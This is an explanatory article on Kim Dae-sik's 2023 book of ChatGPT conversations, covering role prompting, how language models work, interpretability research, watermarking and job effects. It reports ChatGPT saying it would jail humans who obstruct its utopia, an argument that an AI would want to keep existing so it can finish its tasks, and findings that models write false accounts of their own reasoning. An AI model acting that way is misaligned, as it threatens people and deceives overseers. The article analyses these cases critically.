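# Kim Dae-sik's "Questions for ChatGPT about the Future of Humanity" (2023)

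## How the book was made and what ChatGPT answered

*Questions for ChatGPT about the Future of Humanity* (챗GPT에게 묻는 인류의 미래) is a book of conversations between Kim Dae-sik, a South Korean brain scientist, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Kim held the conversations in January 2023, and the publisher East Asia (동아시아) released the book at the end of February, crediting ChatGPT as his co-author. The conversations cover love, justice, happiness, the dangers facing humanity, God and death. They are interesting in large part because they show how much ChatGPT's answers changed when Kim asked differently.

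Kim teaches electrical engineering at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and previously held posts at the University of Minnesota and Boston University. When UNIST (2023), another Korean science university, announced a lecture on the book, it listed neuroscience, high-field magnetic resonance imaging and "brain reverse engineering" among his fields. He also writes for the general public. The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Dae-sik's Special Lecture on 'How Parents Should Use ChatGPT'* introduced him as a bestselling author and a familiar face on television. He was still appearing on television in May 2026, when he told viewers of a KBS2 show that his advice to address AI in the polite forms of Korean had been half a joke and half serious, according to Financial News' *You Should Use Honorifics with ChatGPT* (2026).

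English-language sources give the book different titles, including *Conversations with ChatGPT*, *Ask ChatGPT About the Future of Mankind* and *The Future of Humanity Asked to ChatGPT*, and spell the author's given name Dae-sik, Dae-shik or Daesik.

### What kind of machine Kim was talking to

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model starts from the prompt, the text a user enters. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. *AI Writer ChatGPT Emerges*, a March 2023 report in The Asia Business Daily, illustrated this with the fragment "The President of the Republic of Korea is", which ChatGPT continues smoothly.

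In symbols, if x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … yₙ are the tokens of the answer, then the probability of getting that answer is

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, … yₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The letter x matters most for a reader of Kim's book because it stands for more than the latest question. It also includes what the user and the model have already written in the same chat, up to a length limit. Kim could not change what the model had learned, but everything he typed changed x.

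A model with only this training is poor at conversation because it continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question may well be another question, as in a school exam. OpenAI therefore added a second round of training based on human ratings. People wrote sample answers and ranked answers that the model had produced. A separate network learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI then adjusted the model to make highly ranked kinds of answer more likely.

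Suppose a devout rater and an atheist both score answers to the question "Does God exist?" An answer that takes a side will annoy one of them. A summary of the main positions, with a remark that people differ, will annoy neither very much, so it gets decent marks from both. The raters also followed OpenAI's written guidelines, which favoured caution. Over many thousands of comparisons, this process produced a chatbot that, in early 2023, answered most deep questions with a polite survey of opinion.

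Kim later published an example of this style in *챗GPT에게 묻는 한국의 미래* ("Asking ChatGPT about Korea's Future"; Kim, 2023), an article for Seoul National University's Asia Center. The article opens with an essay that he had asked ChatGPT to write on the opportunities and crises facing South Korea in the age of AI. The essay starts with economic growth and advances in medicine, education and security, then turns, with a "however", to job losses, inequality, privacy and misuse. It closes with an appeal to government, business, universities and civil society to work together. Kim found the grammar perfect but the content not particularly fresh. An essay on both opportunities and crises would be two-sided anyway, so the human ratings can't be the only reason for its balance.

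### A month of sessions

At a press conference on 27 February 2023, Kim said he "wanted to see how far ChatGPT" could go, as Hwang (2023) reported for the Korea Herald in *ChatGPT sparks trend in publication and sales of related books*. He chose questions that philosophers and scientists themselves find hard to answer, so he could not mark the replies right or wrong, but he could observe whether ChatGPT gave definite answers.

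The work took up most of January. Kim and ChatGPT conversed in English over more than ten sessions, according to The Asia Business Daily. Press reports do not give his reason for choosing English over Korean, though ChatGPT worked better in English. The Asia Business Daily's *The Quest New Release 'The Generative AI Revolution'*, an article about a different book on ChatGPT, attributed the chatbot's high error rate in Korean to a shortage of Korean training data.

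Hwang reports that five people then translated the conversations into Korean, each taking the parts in their own field. One of them was Choo Seo-yeon, whom the journal review *챗GPT에(게) 묻다* ("Ask ChatGPT") names in its heading with "and others". Dividing the text this way makes sense for a book that covers justice, death and how software works, since a word like "justice" or "consciousness" has different standard Korean translations in different disciplines. It must also have saved time, because the last January session was about four weeks before 28 February, the publication date given in KED Global's *Korea's first ChatGPT-authored, AI-proofread book due this week* (2023). Snowfox Books used Papago, a machine translator, for its own ChatGPT book, which was due the same month, and the translation took two hours.

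ChatGPT's answers were translated from English into Korean, and Korean newspapers with English editions then printed some of them in English again. These English quotations may be the original wording or translations of the Korean, so they are good evidence of an answer's general meaning but poor evidence for any argument that depends on a single word.

The journal review lists the book's topics as human relationships and love, justice and happiness, the risks that humanity faces, the existence of God, and death. The publisher told KED Global that the chatbot also explains to its human co-author how the software works. ChatGPT could not observe its own workings. Like its account of love, its account of language models drew on text that people had written on the subject, along with whatever OpenAI had trained it to reply when users asked what it was. The explanation may have been correct,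 and probably was on the basics, but it carried no more authority than a competent encyclopedia entry.

Kim also wrote an epilogue, in which he describes ChatGPT as an echo or mirror of human thought. He and ChatGPT are jointly credited, and their roles are fairly clear. Kim chose the subjects, asked the questions and drew the conclusions, and ChatGPT supplied the answers.

It is less clear how much of the conversations reached print. Nine days before publication, KED Global reported that the book "summarizes" them. The reporter may have used the word loosely, but if it is accurate, Kim or his editors condensed the exchanges, and the printed answers would be a selection from a larger and quite possibly duller set. Kim spoke openly about the dull answers at the press conference, because his method began with them.

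### The AI from the 31st century

The Asia Business Daily wrote that ChatGPT answered "much like a seasoned politician" in the early sessions. Asked about the future of humanity, it gave the safe answer that things could turn out as a dystopia or a utopia. Kim then told ChatGPT to assume that it was an AI from the 31st century, and it stated definitely that humanity had lost its autonomy and freedom as the use of AI grew.

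An instruction of this sort is a role prompt, a prompt that tells the model to answer as a given character. It works because the model has learned from the writing of many different kinds of people, and has to settle, from the words in front of it, what kind of text it is continuing. One can picture the calculation as a weighted average over possible speakers s:

P(answer | prompt) = Σₛ P(s | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, s)

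Take a toy case with invented numbers and only two speakers, a careful assistant and a narrator from the far future. Say the assistant declares human freedom lost in 1 answer out of 100, and the narrator does so in 60 out of 100. Asked the bare question, the model gives the assistant a weight of 98% and the narrator 2%, so the gloomy answer turns up with a probability of 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.60, or about 2%. Now Kim adds his sentence, and the weights become 10% and 90%. The same sum gives 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.60, or about 54%. Neither speaker has changed its mind about anything. Only the weights have moved. (A real model keeps no such list of speakers, and the formula is just a convenient way to describe its behaviour.)

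Kim's choice of role also made a cautious answer unlikely, because it changed the tense. For ChatGPT in January 2023 the next thousand years were the future, and people naturally use "could be" when they talk about the future. For an AI in the 31st century the same years are history, which people write in the past tense and mostly without hedging. The pessimism probably has a separate source. Nearly all the text in which an artificial mind looks back from a distant century is science fiction, and science fiction about artificial minds tends to describe a loss of freedom.

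The role also meant that the model wasn't answering in its own voice. Its training had made it most guarded when it did, because raters had rewarded balance in those answers. They had also rewarded doing what the user asked, and here the user was asking for a character with opinions.

Other users found the trick independently. A contributor to Boundary Language (2023), a Pennsylvania State University website, described how Iraj Ghoochani got ChatGPT to speak as the Argentine short-story writer Jorge Luis Borges and obtained some surprising insights and a poem. The contributor then tried a related approach, opening a session with the story of HAL, the computer that runs a space mission in Arthur C. Clarke's fiction.

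For Kim's example, the newspaper reports one answer from before the instruction and one from after it. Because the model chooses its tokens partly by chance, the same prompt can produce different answers, so one pair cannot show how much of the change came from the added sentence. Measuring that would require submitting both versions many times and comparing the answers, which Kim did not do. But he did describe a pattern across sessions, which makes luck a less likely explanation. In Hwang's account of the press conference, the answers were vague when the questions were abstract and became more concrete once Kim coordinated his questions thoroughly.

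That account also points to a second mechanism besides role-play, which is that a narrow question leaves fewer acceptable answers. "What is justice?" invites a survey of theories, while asking whether a particular person acted justly in a particular case pushes ChatGPT towards a verdict. Press reports do not separate the two effects, which probably worked together in Kim's sessions.

### Heaven, hell and jail

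The exchange that reads most like a threat began when Kim asked ChatGPT what heaven and hell were to it. Hwang quotes only the half of the answer about heaven: "Heaven to me is when everything works as programmed." Kim then asked what ChatGPT would do when humans failed to conform to this utopia. ChatGPT replied that it would try to convince them. If they continued to get in the way, it said, "I'll put them in jail."

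Each of Kim's questions contained assumptions that ChatGPT's answer adopted. By asking what heaven is *to you*, he assumed a speaker for whom some states of the world are better than others. Nothing in Hwang's report indicates that Kim assigned ChatGPT a role here, but the words "to you" have much the same effect as a role prompt. They call for a machine with a point of view, and the most familiar thing for such a machine to want is that everything should run properly. Kim assumed much more in the second question, namely that the machine had a utopia, that human beings stood in its way, and that it could do something about them. After that, a reply in which the machine does nothing would be strange. In fiction about robots, and in a fair amount of political history, such a scene usually moves from persuasion to force.

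The newspaper quotes only two lines of the conversation, and the prompt may have included more. Earlier turns in a session are part of the prompt, so if Kim had already spent half an hour discussing machine rule with ChatGPT, that would also have influenced the answer.

Before calling the answer a plan, we would want some sign that the intention existed apart from the question. It might reappear under neutral wording or in a new session, or show in something the system did. The ChatGPT of January 2023 carried nothing over between conversations and could only write text in a chat window, so it had no way to jail anyone. If Kim had asked what heaven is to a machine that loves human unpredictability, ChatGPT would very likely have written warmly about that unpredictability, and that answer would have been no better evidence of its intentions.

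Still, the answer shows that the scene most readily available in the model's training text was a coercive one. The reassuring reading of the exchange also depends on this system being able only to talk. If software can act on what it writes, a scripted line about removing obstacles could become an instruction that it carries out, whether or not it has anything that could be called an intention.

Journalists still put questions like Kim's to chatbots, but with a different design. Lee (2026), in *AI가 인류 멸종시킨다면?* ("What if AI wipes out humanity?"), described for ZDNet Korea how Business Insider had asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, in identical words, what an end of humanity brought about by AI would look like. Lee's headline describes the answers as chilling. Because the wording was the same, readers can learn something about the four products from differences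 between the answers. Kim instead varied the wording and used only ChatGPT, which is the better way to find out how wording affects the answers. Neither design shows what a chatbot would do to anyone, and Business Insider's question, like Kim's second one, presupposes the catastrophe.

### Kim's advice on asking

Kim concluded from these sessions that "how to ask questions" is the key. According to Hwang, the message throughout the book is that people need to learn how to communicate with AI. Hwang also quotes Kim's comparison of ChatGPT to a library that contains infinite information. On this view, the information is already there, and users need skill to find it.

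The comparison suits some uses of a chatbot better than the ones in Kim's book. A library book has the same text no matter who borrows it or how they ask for it. But ChatGPT composed the sentence about humanity's lost freedom when asked to speak from the 31st century, and a different prompt would have produced a different history of the same thousand years.

If the aim is a livelier discussion of justice or death, a role prompt is a sensible tool. Kim's results support this, since only the definite reply gave him something to argue with. But if the aim is to learn whether something is true, an answer that changes with the wording is a reason for doubt. Asking well then means putting the question several ways and trusting mainly what stays the same.

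The poet Iain S. Thomas and the technologist Jasmine Wang also used the prompt to shape a model's answers, but by a different method. They worked with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and they too named it as co-author. According to the Publishers Weekly review of their book, *What Makes Us Human?*, they first gave the model selected passages from the Bible, the Tao Te Ching and Leonard Cohen's lyrics to teach it "tone, content, and delivery", and then asked it such questions as "What is love?" Scripture in the prompt makes the model likely to continue in a similar style. The reviewer thought the result flashy and insubstantial, and a well-made prompt can indeed improve the style of an answer without much changing its substance.

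Kim later wrote another book on prompting with the choreographer Kim Hye-yeon. It is about what they call "Homopromptus", which the bookseller Librairie Coréenne describes as a new kind of human, dependent on input.

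## What Kim concluded about how language models work

At the press conference for the book on 27 February 2023, Kim said ChatGPT was not an artificial intelligence that "thinks and judges on its own, yet". In his view, it only gave a good summary of what people already knew. According to Hwang, he also said that it did not understand the questions it answered. In the epilogue, he called it "an existential echo or a mirror that reflects human thoughts and sentences".

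The echo comparison is right about where ChatGPT's material came from, since people wrote nearly all the text it learned from. It also fits the exchange about heaven and jail, where ChatGPT's answers adopted the assumptions in Kim's questions, much as an echo returns the caller's own voice. But Kim also denied that ChatGPT understands anything. That doesn't follow from the origin of its material, because law students also learn from other people's writing and can still understand the law.

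The word "yet" limits Kim's denial to the ChatGPT of early 2023. He was presumably speaking Korean, so the exact word may be a translator's, but he made the same point that day in his other comparison, when he called ChatGPT a teaser for stronger AI, "like a model house before a new city is built". Korean developers often sell flats before they build them and show buyers a furnished sample. It would be a mistake to judge the city by that sample, or stronger AI by ChatGPT.

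### From tokens to weights

A language model can continue the Asia Business Daily's unfinished sentence, "The President of the Republic of Korea is", by drawing one token at a time according to calculated probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers and each word counted as one token, that it gives "Moon" a probability of 40%, "elected" 25%, "the" 15%, "Yoon" 1% and all other tokens together 19%. If it draws "elected", it calculates new probabilities for the next token, and might give "by" 60%. The chance of continuing with "elected by" is then 0.25 × 0.60, or 15%.

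"Moon" comes first in this made-up list because the training text behind the ChatGPT that Kim used largely ended in 2021, when Moon Jae-in was president. The most likely continuation reflects what people had written, which was out of date by January 2023 because Yoon Suk-yeol had taken office in May 2022. If the fragment were changed to "In 1999 the President of the Republic of Korea was", most of the probability should move to Kim Dae-jung.

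Hwang's report is misleading about where such probabilities come from. It says Kim explained that ChatGPT "combines" more than 300 billion tokens to find the best answer, though the verb may be Hwang's. The number matches the amount of text OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the model family from which ChatGPT descends. That text shaped the model during training, and ChatGPT does not go through it when someone asks a question.

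In training, the model sees a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next token. A formula then scores the result as

loss = −ln P(the token that actually came next)

The loss is about 0.92 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.40, and about 0.22 if it gave it 0.80. The training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, to lower the loss, then moves on to more text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. After training, the model has its weights and the prompt to work with. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic whom Ingram quotes, says that anyone looking inside such a model sees "billions of numbers".

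A model can still recite a famous speech, because training on many copies made each word very likely to follow the ones before it. Most answers are not recitations. The model's weights hold regularities that are useful for prediction, and Kim's description of an echo differs from what he wrote two months later mainly over how deep those regularities go.

### The essay of April 2023

On 24 April 2023, eight weeks after the press conference, Seoul National University's Asia Center published Kim's essay on Korea's future. ChatGPT wrote the essay's opening, which contains all of its policy advice, including calls for retraining programmes and stronger data protection. Kim's own text starts under the heading "A short history of artificial intelligence".

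In Kim's account, AI had failed at language for longer than at any other problem. In the 1950s, he writes, specialists expected to automate translation from Russian into English within six months. Researchers then spent decades trying to explain the world to machines in hand-written rules. Learning from data worked for images after 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's team in Toronto showed what deep neural networks could do. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa still understood people badly. Language was harder, Kim argues, because word order changes meaning, so a machine has to keep track of everything earlier in a sentence. Google's transformer, a network design from 2017, made that possible for long texts. Trained on enough data, it produces what Kim calls a "probabilistic map" of language.

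Kim also makes some much bolder claims. He writes that ChatGPT thinks logically, although nobody taught it mathematics or logic, and that larger models gain abilities no one expected. According to Kim, nobody understands exactly how these models produce suitable sentences. He adds that generative AI may even be evolving into AGI, a system that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks, which he regards as the first stage of "strong AI".

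"Nobody taught it" is true in a narrow sense. No programmer wrote rules of inference into ChatGPT, but it could learn from many examples of reasoning in its training text, which included textbooks, worked solutions and a good deal of computer code. Kim was right about the gap in human knowledge, and the developers agree with him. Anthropic (2025) wrote that its Claude models develop their own strategies during training, and that the company does not understand how they do most of what they do.

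The two accounts conflict as worded. In February Kim said that ChatGPT did not understand questions, but in April he wrote that machines able to understand human language had begun to appear. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, between the two, which might explain the change, but the essay doesn't mention it. More likely, Kim used "understand" in two senses. In February he was denying that ChatGPT had a mind that thinks and judges for itself. In April he was contrasting it with voice assistants that miss the point of a request, and by that standard it clearly understood.

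A machine can both predict text and understand it, because "predict the next token" describes a task without specifying how the machine does it. In a LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a commenter who appears to be one of the researchers behind the work gives an example. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", it must already have settled on a word that starts with a vowel. Training that rewards only predicting the next token therefore also rewards working out something about what comes after it.

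Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2021, argue that text contains only the form of language, so a system that has never seen a star has nothing to attach the word "star" to. If understanding requires such contact with the world, the ChatGPT of 2023 did not understand, however well it answered. But researchers can test for a weaker kind of understanding by checking whether a model represents a fact internally, and whether changing that representation changes the model's answer to match.

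### What researchers found inside

Kim's own argument in April relied on models' observed behavior, specifically the abilities that appeared as they grew. Jason Wei and colleagues had collected such cases in 2022 under the name "emergent abilities", meaning skills that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. Within days of Kim's essay, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If a test counts an answer only when all ten of its tokens are right, steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden jump in the score. A model that gets each token right half the time will pass about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token it passes 11% of the time, and at 95% it passes 60%. The objection weakens the idea that abilities appear suddenly, but not Kim's point that bigger models could do things no one had specifically trained them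 to do.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) later used the choice between "a" and "an" to test both questions. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, they gave unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" to five sizes of Qwen-3, an open model family. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always chose "a". Performance rose with size, and the model with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

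Hanna and Ameisen also looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that respond to a recognisable concept. Features for "accountant" were already active before the model wrote "an". When the researchers switched such features off, the models did worse on sentences that needed "an". Making the features five times stronger sharply improved performance in cases where a model had failed, while boosting random features did not help. The boost also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, so part of the mechanism existed even in models that often got the answer wrong. This supports a version of Kim's claim about size in which the ability develops gradually as models grow.

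The planning was very short-range, though. Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if an internal representation causes a later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. The largest model rhymed its couplets about 60% of the time, but it mostly wrote the second line without preparing for the rhyme and retrieved the right sound near the end. Strengthening the features for a different rhyme often changed the final word but did not make the rest of the line lead up to it any better.

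In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic present evidence of longer planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed that feature, Haiku wrote towards "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted a planned word of their own, "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with it 70% of the time.

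It is still unclear how common this is. *What's the plan?* (2026) found planning circuits similar to Haiku's in other models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) cites work in which most open models of up to 30 billion weights kept the relevant information at the last word of the first line and did not move it to the line break as Haiku did. It also warns that finding information inside a model does not prove that the model uses it, so the strongest evidence comes from experiments that change a feature and observe the output.

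One such experiment bears on whether ChatGPT's successors only return sentences. Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found a memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin, but they also found two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. When they replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California and left the prompt unchanged, the model answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it were only repeating a sentence about Dallas. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model relied largely on the same features in all three languages, so what it had learned was not tied to particular words.

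Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from the successes. Haiku dates from October 2024, and nobody ran these experiments on the ChatGPT that Kim questioned. The experiments show that a system trained to predict text can reason in steps, but not how often Kim's chatbot did so when it discussed justice or death. It may be fair to describe those answers as good summaries.

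"A good summary of man-made knowledge" no longer describes the technology in general. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026, with results on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them for errors within a day. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it published results on roughly one in eleven. A summary of the existing literature cannot contain the solution to a problem that the literature leaves open. The model is still an echo in the sense that it learned its methods from human mathematics, but this is also true of every human mathematician.

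### Why a chatbot is a poor witness about itself

None of this settles whether a language model is conscious, in the sense of having any experience at all. A system could work out that Dallas is in Texas without feeling anything. Kim has treated a machine self as something that may come in the future. In a later newspaper column, *Will AI Also Try to Have a Unique Self?*, he argues that an AI would want to keep existing because otherwise it could not finish its tasks. It would need a goal for this, but not feelings. He then suggests that AIs able to share all their knowledge and experience would become identical, and that such an AI might want a self of its own most of all. This step is weaker, because an AI may know that separate selves are possible without having any reason to want one.

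Asking the machine does not help much, because ChatGPT's statements about an inner life have the same sources as its account of how it works, namely human writing and OpenAI's training. In terms of probability, a statement S should change our opinion only through the ratio

P(S | the model is conscious) / P(S | the model is not conscious)

If training makes a chatbot deny having feelings 95 times out of 100 whether or not it has them, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the denial is not evidence either way. A claim to have feelings is not evidence either if a role prompt would produce it in any model trained on science fiction.

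Models also give wrong accounts of how they do much simpler tasks. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum at about 92, another determined that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning to add. *What's the plan?* cites a similar result from 2023, in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers and the models frequently wrote reasoning that justified those answers.

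Later in 2025, Jack Lindsey tested self-reports more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces inside a Claude model, added that pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Because Lindsey knew which concept had been added, the model's answer could be checked, unlike a chatbot's answer when someone asks whether it is sad. Claude Opus 4.1, among the best performers, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. Some self-reports therefore depend on what is happening inside the model, but a system could pass such a test without experiencing anything.

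## What Kim concluded about risks, work and humanity's place

At the press conference on 27 February 2023, Kim complained that ChatGPT "creates lies in a very stylish way", The Asia Business Daily reported. He thought it could produce enough convincing fake news to cause confusion. As a remedy, he pointed to watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in word choice that let software recognise AI-written text. He said that watermarking worked at the time on texts longer than half an A4 page, and that preparations to introduce it were under way.

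### Stylish lies and watermarks

Kim would not have said that ChatGPT knows the truth and hides it, as a liar does, but the word "stylish" fits. A model learns grammar and tone from almost every sentence in its training text, while a particular fact may appear only a few times or never. It can therefore write in the style of a news report without having the facts the report needs.

Kim's worry went further in his Asia Center essay two months later. He wrote that in a future of unlimited fake news, most people might no longer sense the difference between true and false, or take any interest in it. A label can help readers who can't tell the two apart only if they care about the difference, and Kim proposed nothing for readers who don't.

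Labelling requires a way to recognise machine-written text. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) had introduced a tool for this four weeks before the press conference. On a set of difficult English texts, the tool correctly flagged 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. If a teacher ran it on 100 essays, 20 of them by ChatGPT, at those rates it would flag about 5 of the 20 and about 7 of the other 80, so a flagged essay would more likely be a student's own work than ChatGPT's. The tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and did much worse in languages other than English, so it was poorly suited to detecting machine-written fake news in Korean. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

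Kim was talking about a different technique, so that failure doesn't refute him. OpenAI's tool took finished text from any source and guessed whether AI had written it. With a watermark, the company that runs the model plants a pattern while the model is writing and later checks for it. Kim was probably thinking of a project inside OpenAI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working there, had described it in a public lecture in November 2022 and said that a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal. Half an A4 page of English is about 250 words, or somewhat more than 300 tokens, so the two figures agree. But OpenAI was still withholding the watermarking tool in August 2024.

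Google went ahead and built a watermark, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. SynthID-Text changes only the random draw of each token, not the model's token probabilities. It uses a secret key and the last four tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, and repeats this to produce several independent sets of scores.

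In a version with three sets, the program draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities and pairs them off. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score in the first set wins, and chance decides a tie. The four winners meet again under the second set of scores and the last two under the third. The final winner goes into the text. Anyone with the key can later recompute the scores and take their average:

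Score = (sum of the 0s and 1s for all tokens) / (number of sets × number of tokens)

Human writing should average about 0.5, since its author chose the words without the key, and watermarked text should average more. Suppose the watermark lifts the average of a single set of scores to 0.6. Chance alone typically moves the average of T tokens by about 0.5/√T. For 25 tokens, roughly a sentence, that is 0.10, as large as the watermark's effect. For 400 tokens it is 0.025, a quarter of the effect. We should therefore expect detection to require a minimum length like Kim's half page, though the exact figure depends on the text.

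It depends especially on how much the model's next word can vary. If one word has nearly all the probability, all eight candidates may be the same token, and the tournament changes nothing. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models' word choices tend to vary less, and that training on human ratings can reduce the variety further. So the training that led ChatGPT to answer Kim like a politician can also make such answers harder to mark.

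In a live test on about 20 million Gemini responses, users gave thumbs up and thumbs down at practically the same rates with and without the watermark. The watermark also performed consistently across languages. Its limits matter more for fake news, because paraphrasing a text with another model weakens the mark, and a forger can choose a model that has none. Watermarks are also hard to enforce on open models that people run on their own computers. Detectors of the kind OpenAI withdrew are still available for text without a watermark, but they perform inconsistently and may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing as AI-generated more often.

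Kim's figure of half a page is about right for unedited text from a company that takes part in watermarking. A watermark is weak protection against people who set out to deceive, and a false headline is much shorter than half a page. The mark also identifies only where a text came from, so it can't distinguish an honest summary by Gemini from a false one, or flag a lie that someone typed by hand.

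South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI to tell users that their products use it and to label the output as AI-generated. For realistic fake images, sound and video, the notice must be easy for users to recognise. These duties apply to the companies that supply the AI and do not cover the people Kim was worried about, who copy chatbot articles onto fake news sites.

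### Mass-produced ideas

Kim said in February 2023 that the professions of writer, professor, journalist and lawyer would survive ChatGPT, but that writers and professors who used it well might drive out those who did not. He gave an economic reason to expect large changes in a keynote speech in Seoul on 24 October that year, which Asia Economy's *The Year ChatGPT Made Mass Production of Intellectual Labor Possible* (2023) summarised. He argued that factory automation raised productivity in manufacturing throughout the 20th century, while productivity elsewhere stagnated because nobody could automate thinking. Tolstoy took six years to write *War and Peace*, and even the most advanced computer would not have let him write it in six minutes. Kim argued that generative AI removes that limit and lets machines mass-produce intellectual labour. He wanted experts to verify what the machines produce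 and select from it.

In support, he cited an experiment from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. He said human ideas tend to be average, while machines come up with both very good and very strange ones. He was probably referring to a working paper that Christian Terwiesch and three co-authors released that year. According to its abstract, reproduced in the Mack Institute's *New Working Paper Finds ChatGPT A Better Innovation “Ideator” Than MBA Students*, ChatGPT's ideas were better on average and varied more in quality.

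Variation is valuable in this setting because a company can throw bad ideas away. If quality follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best of 100 ideas will lie at around

μ + 2.5σ

so one extra point of spread improves the best idea more than one extra point of average quality. On Kim's account, the very strange ideas cost little as long as someone sorts them out.

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, give the full design and a somewhat different result. In 2021, 50 students in a product design course proposed physical products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers picked 200 of these ideas at random. GPT-4 generated 100 ideas from the students' prompt and another 100 from the same prompt with six successful ideas from earlier classes added. About 20 college-age Americans rated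 each idea by how likely they were to buy the product, on a five-point scale that the researchers converted to percentages. A separate panel rated novelty.

| Source of ideas | Ideas | Average purchase intent | Average novelty | Ideas among the best 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 200 | 40.4% | 40.6% | 5 |
| GPT-4, same prompt | 100 | 46.4% | 36.7% | 15 |
| GPT-4, with six examples | 100 | 49.3% | 36.1% | 20 |

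Kim was right about the very good ideas, since GPT-4 produced 35 of the best 40. Polish doesn't seem to explain this, though Kim could have suspected it did, given what he had said about stylish lies. When the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style, the ratings hardly changed.

The "very strange" ideas are harder to find. The spread in quality was about the same in all three pools, and GPT-4's ideas beat the students' at every level, including the weakest. If anything, GPT-4's ideas were more conventional, since raters found them slightly less novel and they resembled one another more. Kim can't be blamed for missing this in October 2023, when the working paper reported the opposite about spread. The averages barely changed between the two versions (Penn Today gave 40%, 47% and 49% in 2023), but the raters came from different online platforms, which may explain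 the different findings on spread.

Terwiesch and colleagues also found ways to restore much of the missing variety, such as telling the model to answer as a range of characters. Kim's 31st-century AI was one such character. Each character adds one new angle, so a brainstorming session could reasonably use a few dozen.

The Wharton researchers agreed with Kim on the need for checking. PYMNTS's *Who can produce better business ideas* quotes their view that the bottleneck shifts "from generating ideas to evaluating ideas". But they left the evaluation to potential customers, whereas Kim would have used experts. They relied on earlier research by Laura Kornish and Karl Ulrich, who found that average purchase intent in the target market was the best single indicator of an idea's value, and that no individual judge, expert or novice, was especially good at estimating that value. Kim's advice suits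 a contract or a diagnosis, which can be wrong whatever the public thinks, but twenty students are probably better than experts at judging a $50 gadget.

His larger claim, that generative AI solves the productivity problem, has not yet come true in South Korea. In June 2026, three Bank of Korea researchers reported that AI saved workers 3.9% of their time, or about an hour and a half a week, but that this saving did not raise productivity, according to Central Banking's *Time saved by AI does not increase output*. A firm produces more only if its workers use the saved time for something useful.

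### Young workers

The professions Kim named still exist. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the labour market*, a chapter of a report on Korea, finds little evidence that AI has reduced the total number of jobs, though it has affected some groups more than others.

The Bank of Korea has identified young people as one such group. Asia Economy's *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder* reported that jobs for people aged 15 to 29 fell by 211,000 from July 2022 to July 2025, and that 208,000 of those were in fields highly exposed to AI. Youth employment dropped by 8.8% in professional services such as law and accounting, and by 11.2% in programming and related services. It dropped by 20.4% in publishing, but Korean statistics include software publishers in that category, so the figure is not mainly about books.

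The bank's next count, which Asia Economy's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026) covered in August, put the loss of youth jobs at 285,000 over four years, with 94% of the loss in highly exposed industries. People in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs over the same period, 173,000 of them in those industries. Young people made up 29.3% of new hires in 2024–2026, down from 36.9% before the pandemic.

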